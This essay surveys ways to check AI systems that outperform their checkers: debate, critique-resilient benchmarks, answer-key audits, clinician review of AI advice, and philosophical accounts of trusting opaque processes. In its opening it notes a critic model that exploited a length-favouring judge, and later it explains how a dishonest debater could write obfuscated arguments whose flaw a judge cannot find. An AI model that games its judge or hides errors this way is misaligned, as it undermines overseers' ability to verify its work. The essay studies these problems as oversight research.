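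The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for a careful objection. An evaluator who has tested a judge on one system therefore needs to retest the judge after the system has been trained against it.

### Critique-resilient benchmarking

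An evaluator can also use critics to score systems without an answer key. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call an answer "critique-resilient", and count it as correct, if no critic in a chosen set can show a specific error that survives review within a fixed budget. A person must be able to verify the error from a short extract, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof or a test on which a program fails. An upheld error shows that the answer is wrong, but a critique-resilient answer may still contain errors that these critics missed.

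One model writes a question and its own answer, and a second model can challenge either. If the challenge succeeds, the question is dropped from the test. Otherwise the second model answers the question, and the first model accepts the answer or objects to it. It can object that the answer contains an error or omits a step needed to check it. The two models debate the objection, and the other models then vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. If the vote is split, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science rule on that objection alone.

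Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on questions from 44 fields of mathematics. In 78 of the 1,897 usable pairings of a question with an answering model, the model gave no answer. The question writers accepted 1,201 answers and objected to about 620. The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of these objections and unanimously rejected 10. People ruled on the remaining 44, as well as on 17 disputes about the questions or the question writers' own answers.

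The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 differ so much in ability that almost any sensible method would rank them correctly. The four strongest models clustered at the top.

Individual models agreed with the human judges on 87% to 93% of the claims that people decided. GPT-3.5 was at the top of that range, although it failed every question written by the four strongest models. This supports the idea that judging one claim is much easier than answering the question. But a defender could concede during the debate, and even a weak model can recognise a concession. The human judges could also consult language models, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the models'.

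The larger weakness is in the 1,201 answers that drew no objection. Only one critic, the model that wrote the question, checked each answer, so a wrong answer counted as correct if that model missed the mistake.

### Revising the answer key

Audit-then-score keeps the answer key but lets a system challenge it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *DeepFact* to check claims in long, AI-written research reports. They asked specialists, mostly doctoral students, to check reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

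The audit then proceeded as follows:

1. An AI system checks the same claims and gives a verdict on each.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits its evidence.
3. A specialist compares this evidence with the reasons recorded in the key and either keeps or revises the answer.
4. The researchers score the system against the revised key.

The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3%, and then 90.9% after audits of three successively stronger systems. The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling, because the number of disagreements fell each time.

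Huang and colleagues also break down the individual answers, and their figures match the first audit. The specialists corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct AI verdict on 22.4% of the hidden claims. A wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%, and they rejected a wrong verdict on another 13.3%. They ended up more accurate than they had been alone and than the AI system, which was right on about 73%.

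Part of this improvement may come from the specialists becoming more suspicious. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result is good evidence that an AI system's help lets specialists find more planted errors, but weaker evidence that it makes them better at recognising true claims.

Audit-then-score can inflate the challenger's score, as discrepant resolution does, because specialists re-examine only disagreements. Versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, supplied the challenges in two of the three audits. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the final answer key, compared with 69.1% for the best rival using the same underlying model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit the key to a challenger's tendencies, and they plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the answers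 have changed.

An auditor can avoid selecting cases this way by checking every answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) does this for a test of medical calculations. An AI model checks each answer in the key five times and flags it as a likely error if at least four checks find a clinically significant mistake. But the same model later recalculates answers, so it could repeat a mistake it made as auditor.

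### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works in the hospital example because Bob knows the true figures and can always name a false one. In a harder case, he may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing which step of her argument is wrong. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice's argument needs 81 independent claims to be true, and each looks 99% likely. The chance that they are all true is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%, so the argument probably contains an error. But whichever claim Bob disputes, the judge will think it 99% likely to be true, and Alice will win. A dishonest debater could write such an argument deliberately, and finding its flaw might take far more computation than writing it did.

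In prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The estimator can cast doubt on the original claim without locating the error, by giving each smaller claim a probability slightly below 1 and letting the doubts add up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the guarantee that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

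Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims do not change the conclusion much. Alice's argument with 81 claims is not stable. If each claim is 99.9% likely instead of 99%, the chance that they are all true rises from 44% to 92%, and few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of argument that makes the objection worrying, unless Alice can restate it in a more stable form.

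Marro and colleagues offer a simpler reply by letting a critic object that an answer is too obscure to check. If the judges uphold the objection, the answerer loses, even if it supplies the missing steps during the debate. This rule is sensible when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, but it rejects correct answers that have no short explanation. It also doesn't help when every step is stated and plausible, as in Alice's argument.

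Some conclusions do not depend on a chain of steps. A program might diagnose a disease from 40 weak signs, each of which makes the disease slightly more or less likely. The diagnosis could be wrong even if every reading is accurate, because the program gave some signs too much weight. Marro and colleagues accept that their method suits only subjects in which a wrong answer contains an identifiable error. The experiments on programs, puzzles and mathematics problems come from such subjects, so they provide little evidence of how well debate would work for a diagnosis like this one.

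### AI judges that share the system's errors

If a system, its critic and its judge have all learned the same misconception, the critic will not flag the system's wrong answer and the judge will accept it. Shared misconceptions also make statistical estimates of accuracy unreliable. Adding a debate does not help if all the participants share the misconception.

The experiments show signs of this problem. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialist and the AI system were both wrong at first on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors. In the successful pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic. The critic mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and a judge that relies on it is likely to approve them too.

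A model can still catch some of its own mistakes when it reviews a finished answer. The same model served as critic and solver in those experiments, and it was better at checking solutions than at producing them. In all three programming pairings and both puzzle pairings, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions.

Using different models as judges may help further. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges, instructed some to begin with a true belief and others with a false one, and let them discuss a debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of mixed models. In panels made only of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Outnumbered judges in these uniform panels gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels,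 they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

The mixed panels also differed in other ways, because the researchers gave their members varied personal backgrounds. The false beliefs came from instructions, so the experiment does not show whether models from different companies share mistakes learned in training. Panels of seven copies of one model were no more accurate than panels of three.

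An evaluator can measure some of the overlap by planting known errors, as Huang and colleagues did, and counting how many the critics and judges miss. This may underestimate the overlap, because errors that people know how to plant are probably easier to find than errors nobody has noticed.

People can also review a random sample of the verdicts on which all the AI judges agreed. If they examined 100 of the 566 objections that the judges in Marro and colleagues' study unanimously upheld and found no mistakes, the error rate for those objections would probably be below about 3%. Each review would be manageable because the critic has already identified the disputed step. The 1,201 accepted answers are much harder to review because no critic has flagged anything in them, so a reviewer would have to check each one in full.

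## Expert review of individual outputs

Organisations often guard against an AI system's mistakes by having a professional approve or reject each output. In an override, the reviewer replaces the system's answer with their own. Overrides can improve the results even when the system is more accurate than the reviewer on average, but only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes/no cases and is right in 920. An expert reviews them all and overrides 100, of which 40 were system errors. With only two possible answers, those 40 become right and the other 60 become wrong, so the number of right answers is

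920 + 40 − 60 = 900.

The expert caught half of the system's 80 errors but made the results worse overall. When there are two possible answers and an expert overrides n of the system's answers, c of which were wrong, the number of right answers changes by c − (n − c) = 2c − n. Overrides therefore help only if more than half of them correct an error. With more than two possible answers, an expert who spots an error may still replace it with another wrong answer.

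This rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, changing "healthy" to "cancer" is worthwhile when the probability of cancer, p, satisfies 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11. To change "cancer" to "healthy", the expert should be more than 10/11 sure that the patient is well.

Overriding gets harder to justify as systems improve. In the example, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, so overriding is justified only if the expert is more than 11.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This expert overrode 50% of the wrong answers and 6.5% of the right ones, a ratio of only 7.7. If the system had been right in 980 cases, the ratio would have had to exceed 49. An expert who overrides every answer they disagree with is only as accurate as they would be without the system.

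The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether overriding helps. *Learning from Disagreement*, a 2026 paper on clinicians' overrides, cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Those rates could be dangerous or sensible, depending on how many of the alerts were worth acting on.

### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula's prediction. A formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't take the injury into account.

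Meehl did not think such cases were common. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that if 80% of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular offender from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. But someone who predicts that every member of the group will reoffend is right 80% of the time, and a clinician who makes exceptions has to be right more often than that.

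People tend to make too many exceptions to a formula because few of the facts they notice are like a broken leg, which is certain, almost settles the outcome, and is missing from the formula. A doctor may notice that a patient looks unusually fit for her age, but this may change her risk only slightly, and the system may already have accounted for it through her test results. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a reviewer looking for a reason to make an exception can usually find one. Reviewers also often don't learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

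Suppose that 10 of the expert's 100 overrides were broken-leg cases and the expert was right about all of them. The other 90 had weaker grounds, and only 30 of those corrected an error. If the expert had made only the first 10 overrides, the total would have risen from 920 to 930, but the other 90 brought it down to 900.

### Trials of doctors working with AI

In most recent trials, AI advice made doctors more accurate, but the AI system alone did better than doctors who used it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. One group worked without AI. The other group answered, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. A response counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

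*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and commented on the differences. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors gained almost nothing from access to ordinary GPT-4.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
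|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the differences between AI alone and the assisted doctors could be due to chance. In the kidney trial, the gap was 20 points, and much of it came from under-reliance, or giving good advice too little weight. GPT-5's suggestion was correct in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but doctors corrected their answers in only 85 of those cases.

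*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, since updated with newer models) found the same problem with treatment plans. The study gave 101 doctors written cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI access improved the plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged only 1.8 messages on average with GPT-5.4 when they used it, and often left out its good recommendations. Adding all its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced plans that outscored both the doctors' and GPT-5.4's.

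That result suggests that doctors and AI systems make different mistakes, so a combination could beat either one, but this is uncommon in practice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which teams outperformed both the person and the AI system less often than expected. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an earlier study of 227 radiologists, in which the AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had given the output too little weight.

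Training might help people use good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI, so it shows the value of access to a model and not the value of the course. Bentegeac and colleagues, who take the trial as support for training, report that doctors with access to the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%.

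All of these trials used written cases, so they may understate how useful expert review is in a hospital. The doctor and the AI system read the same description, so the doctor never knows a decisive fact that the system lacks. A doctor at the bedside might see, for example, that a patient is not taking her tablets. The trials are good evidence that doctors fail to use sound advice, but they can't show how often a doctor in a hospital would notice a decisive fact that the system lacked.

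### When the AI system is wrong

The opposite mistake is over-reliance, which means accepting bad advice. In the kidney trial, only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the right first answers in the AI group, including those that GPT-5 had confirmed, so this figure probably understates how often people accept bad advice when they receive it.

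Researchers can test directly whether experts over-rely on AI by planting errors in its recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

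Over-reliance may not explain all of that loss. The comparison group had error-free advice on every case, so the doctors with planted errors were missing good advice as well as receiving bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy well below a baseline measured without AI.

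Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

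A reviewer may approve a system's wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant raised their accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Even so, doctors often made the assistant's errors without seeing its suggestions, and telling reviewers to trust the system less would not help them catch such errors.

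Experiments with many planted errors can also make review look more useful than it is. Suppose a reviewer overrides 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer corrects 250 and spoils 50, for a net gain of 200 right answers. If only 80 are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 40 and spoils 92, for a net loss of 52.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a reviewer decide when to override an AI's answer, if wrong answers came with visibly bad reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief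 reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Showing only the diagnosis added 5.0 points and showing a ranked list added 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors.

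Their other results cast doubt on this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list, so the step-by-step group had better advice. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers compared only cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning apparently didn't help them spot these errors, although only a few cases were involved.

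The ranked list did worse. When its first suggestion and the explanation for it were both wrong, radiologists followed the suggestion 80% of the time. A list of alternatives may make the first one look carefully considered. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A fluent explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against something else, such as a marked area on the scan.

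### Ways to organise review

A common proposal is to have reviewers answer before they see the system's output, so that it can't sway them. Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI's answer first, though the second group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

In this test, GPT-4 received the doctor's diagnoses before giving its own, so the two opinions were not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when GPT-4 went first. A hospital could avoid this influence by saving the system's answer before showing it the doctor's.

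Reviewers also have to make a serious effort on the answer they give before seeing the AI's. In the kidney trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Some doctors may have made less effort because they knew help was coming. Answering first also saves no time, but it leaves a record of the doctor's and the AI's independent answers. Once the outcomes are known, a hospital can use that record to calculate which is usually right when they disagree.

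A formula can combine the model's opinion with the expert's if the two are independent. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that gives equal weight to an AI model and a senior doctor. If the model puts the probability of an abnormality at 90% and the doctor puts it at 30%, the combined figure is 60%, so the diagnosis stands. A doctor who is certain that the scan is normal would lower the figure to 45% and reverse the diagnosis. The combination was right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 97% for the model and 96.8% for the senior doctors. The test set had only 100 cases, so the advantage amounts to about one case. The formula also needs an exception for decisive facts, which should get more than half the weight.

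Another option is to review only the cases where the system is unsure. Suppose the system that is right in 920 of 1,000 cases refers its 200 least certain ones to a doctor. On its own, it would be right in 150 of those and 770 of the other 800. If the doctor decides the 200 cases and gets 170 right, the total rises to 940. If the doctor gets only 140 right, it falls to 910. To improve the total, the doctor therefore has to be right in more than 75% of the referred cases, which is much lower than the system's overall accuracy of 92%.

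Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes a similar arrangement, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, used a milder version, in which a second radiologist read only the highest-risk scans. Both designs depend on the system being less confident when it is wrong. In the example, 30 errors are among the 800 cases the doctor never sees.

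Disagreement between AI models can also help identify doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which cue helped. The traffic light would also be less useful for catching natural errors if all the models tend to make them.

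Random audits can find the confident errors that such a filter misses. Wu and colleagues expect hospitals to move from reviewing every output to auditing, because doctors can't keep up with the volume. If auditors obtained biopsies or later outcomes for a random 100 of the 800 unreviewed cases and found four errors, the error rate would be about 4%, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. An audit shows whether the system is safe enough to use without review of every output, but it does not protect the patients outside the sample. Auditing the overrides is just as useful. In the first example, it would have shown that 60 of the 100 overrides were mistakes, and the hospital could have limited overrides to cases where the reviewer can name a decisive fact.

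Hospitals can also measure reviewers' vigilance by adding outputs they know are wrong to a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects. They would withdraw any that the reviewer approves before those outputs affect anyone's care. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes and be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. The hospital should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Reviewers who fear legal blame for approving a mistake may start to reject too many outputs.

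### Loss of skill

All of these designs need reviewers who can judge a case themselves, and working with AI may erode that ability. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight such growths. Doctors found at least one growth of this kind in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

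The doctors were experienced, so the drop is worrying if it reflects a loss of skill. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also covered a visual task that doctors perform in real time, so the result may not apply to someone who reviews written diagnoses.

Trainees may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes a concern that students who use a model to get answers will not learn to think of possible diagnoses themselves. The warnings come mostly from opinion pieces and surveys. The trials of AI assistance do not settle the matter, because they measure how doctors perform with the system, not how they would perform without it a year later.

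A reviewer's gradual loss of skill would be hard to notice while the system is working well, because the reviewer would approve its answers and nearly all of them would be right. The loss would show up in cases the system gets wrong, or when it is unavailable. Hospitals could have doctors handle a random share of cases without AI and compare their answers with later outcomes. This would keep the doctors in practice and reveal any decline, but some patients would get less accurate answers if the system is better than the doctors.

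## Whether a conclusion can be accepted without being understood

Even a reviewer who has kept all their skills may be unable to follow how a system reached its answer. Philosophers call this opacity, and they disagree about whether anyone can be justified in believing an answer from an opaque process.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human limits mean the person could never know all of this. A short program can be opaque to a doctor and clear to the engineer who wrote it, but a climate simulation that performs trillions of calculations is essentially opaque to everyone. Humphreys dates the problem to the 1940s, when computers began to do the calculations between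 a theory and its predictions. He thinks machines are now better authorities than people in a growing number of fields, so people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

### Trusting a reliable process

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two obstacles that make a calculation opaque. People may lack access to its steps, or they may have the steps but be unable to check them all. A complete log of the multiplications inside a neural network would remove only the first obstacle. Believing a result doesn't require checking every step, since people believe weather forecasts that nobody could check that way.

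The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. His illustration is an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but if the machine is good, the next cup is likely to be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works. Durán and Formanek adapt this theory to computers. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable program produced it.

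Goldman's theory does not require a person to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek, however, want scientists to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a program, and they discuss four sources of reliability. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, compare it with models built in other ways, look at how well its techniques have worked before, and ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak evidence on its own.

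Agreement between models needs particular care because the models may share an error. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel. The simulations closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. Durán and Formanek treat the agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, and a mistake in those could have affected both results without making them disagree.

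Each of these methods needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where the chain of support ends. In practice, it often ends with something people can check themselves, such as a measurement, a later outcome, or a short program like Lean's kernel.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a high score does not make a system reliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell ID photos of convicted or wanted people from photos of people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the two original sets of photos really did differ. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so sorting these photos successfully is no reason to believe that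 a face shows whether someone is a criminal.

Looking inside the network might reveal that it relies on the curve of the mouth. That would explain how it sorts the photos, but it would not make the claim about criminals any more credible.

### A good record and a new kind of case

The obvious objection to reliabilism is that a record covers only past cases. Durán replies that reliability is a propensity, which means that a reliable system would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, including ones it has not yet met. He accepts that this range may be narrow. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although Durán notes reports that its makers had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its answers matched or came close to those of local doctors. (That is a low apparent accuracy,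 and the mismatch alone does not show who was wrong.)

Durán's reply makes clear what reliability means, but an evaluator still needs evidence that a particular new case falls within the range. Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 950 right, but only 30 of the 50 that came from bedridden patients. Its answer for the next bedridden patient comes from a process that is right 95% of the time if the process is described as reading X-rays, or 60% if it is described as reading X-rays of bedridden patients. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The narrower figure is usually the better guide, but narrowing the group further, say to bedridden patients over 90 with one lung, may leave no past cases to count.

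Relying on a system's record in new cases therefore takes some understanding of what its success depends on. AlphaFold did well on most proteins but badly on those that switch between two shapes, and its average score did not reveal this weakness. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so a theorem on a new subject gives little reason to doubt it. Computational reliabilism is convincing for the kernel but much less so for a diagnostic program that a different hospital has just started using.

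### Depending on other people's knowledge

Long before computers, people accepted most of what they believed without understanding the evidence for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that relativity is correct, though he cannot read the mathematics that supports it and doubts that he could ever learn to. In his view, a layperson's belief is rational if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. He also argues that laypeople who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with less rational beliefs.

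Hardwig also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, which is a hard condition for an opaque system to meet. A patient may trust a doctor who trusts a program, but nobody at the end of that chain knows why the program gave this diagnosis. The program's testers have evidence of how often it is right, so Hardwig's argument supports believing them when they report an accuracy of 95%. To move from that figure to a belief about this patient, the doctor needs something like computational reliabilism.

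Hardwig says little about how to choose between experts who disagree, beyond asking other experts. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of each one, each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's track record.

Track records transfer best to AI systems. Goldman pointed out that someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, a patient who cannot read a mammogram can understand a count of interval cancers. An evaluator can also run a system on thousands of cases, which no human expert would tolerate, although updating the system may make the results out of date. Outside assessments also transfer fairly well. A system has no degree, but an independent laboratory can test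 it, and the result is as trustworthy as the laboratory's reference standard.

A novice checking a model for bias has to consider its maker, which profits from sales and may choose which results to publish, and its training, which may have rewarded answers that pleased a judge. The other two tests lose much of their value. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add no evidence if they would repeat whatever the guru said, and several models trained on the same texts may be almost as dependent on a shared source. He also thought that a novice who cannot follow the arguments might notice which expert answers objections better. A language model can answer any objection fluently, so this is a poor guide unless someone checks the answers.

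### The four-colour theorem

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have argued about whether to accept results they cannot follow. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer spent about 1,200 hours checking them, which no person could have done by hand.

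The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it. In Appel and Haken's proof, one essential step depends on evidence that the computer and its program worked, much as a result in physics depends on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, whose followers come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have much better grounds for trusting computers.

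Tymoczko was right that the theorem depends on evidence about a machine. But a long proof checked by people also depends on evidence that the checkers were careful, and people make mistakes in long proofs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem with Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, which reduced the trust required. This removed most reasonable doubt about the theorem without making the proof easier to survey. Humphreys regrets that the early debate focused on whether computers had introduced a different sense of "proof".

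### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A mathematician can lack understanding of a theorem even after its proof has passed every check, as a simple example shows. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof uses algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Another proof uses a picture, in which each odd number is an L-shaped row of dots that fits around two sides of a square to make the next larger square. Both proofs establish the theorem, but someone who has seen the picture can also try fitting even numbers around a rectangle of 1 by 2 dots, and find that the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1).

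Mathematicians have so far gained very little of this second kind of knowledge from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford says that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He still reports a consensus that the proof is correct, because the Lean code compiled.

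Maynard says the point of the problem was "the human understanding behind it". Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could also lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only that some fluid can blow up would not give engineers those models.

The headline makes a stronger claim than the mathematicians do. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, and it builds on a method two mathematicians had already developed. The paper is hard to follow, but nothing suggests that it is inherently impossible to understand.

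The Lean proof also differs from the paper in places. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician could understand the paper's argument without knowing how the verified proof works.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a system that wasn't designed to explain itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

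AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, v, such that the product v · z measures how strongly an idea is present in a position. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and worse lines that it had also examined, and required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. (For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Of the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the idea simple.

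The researchers wanted ideas that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those ideas did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than they fit grandmasters' games.

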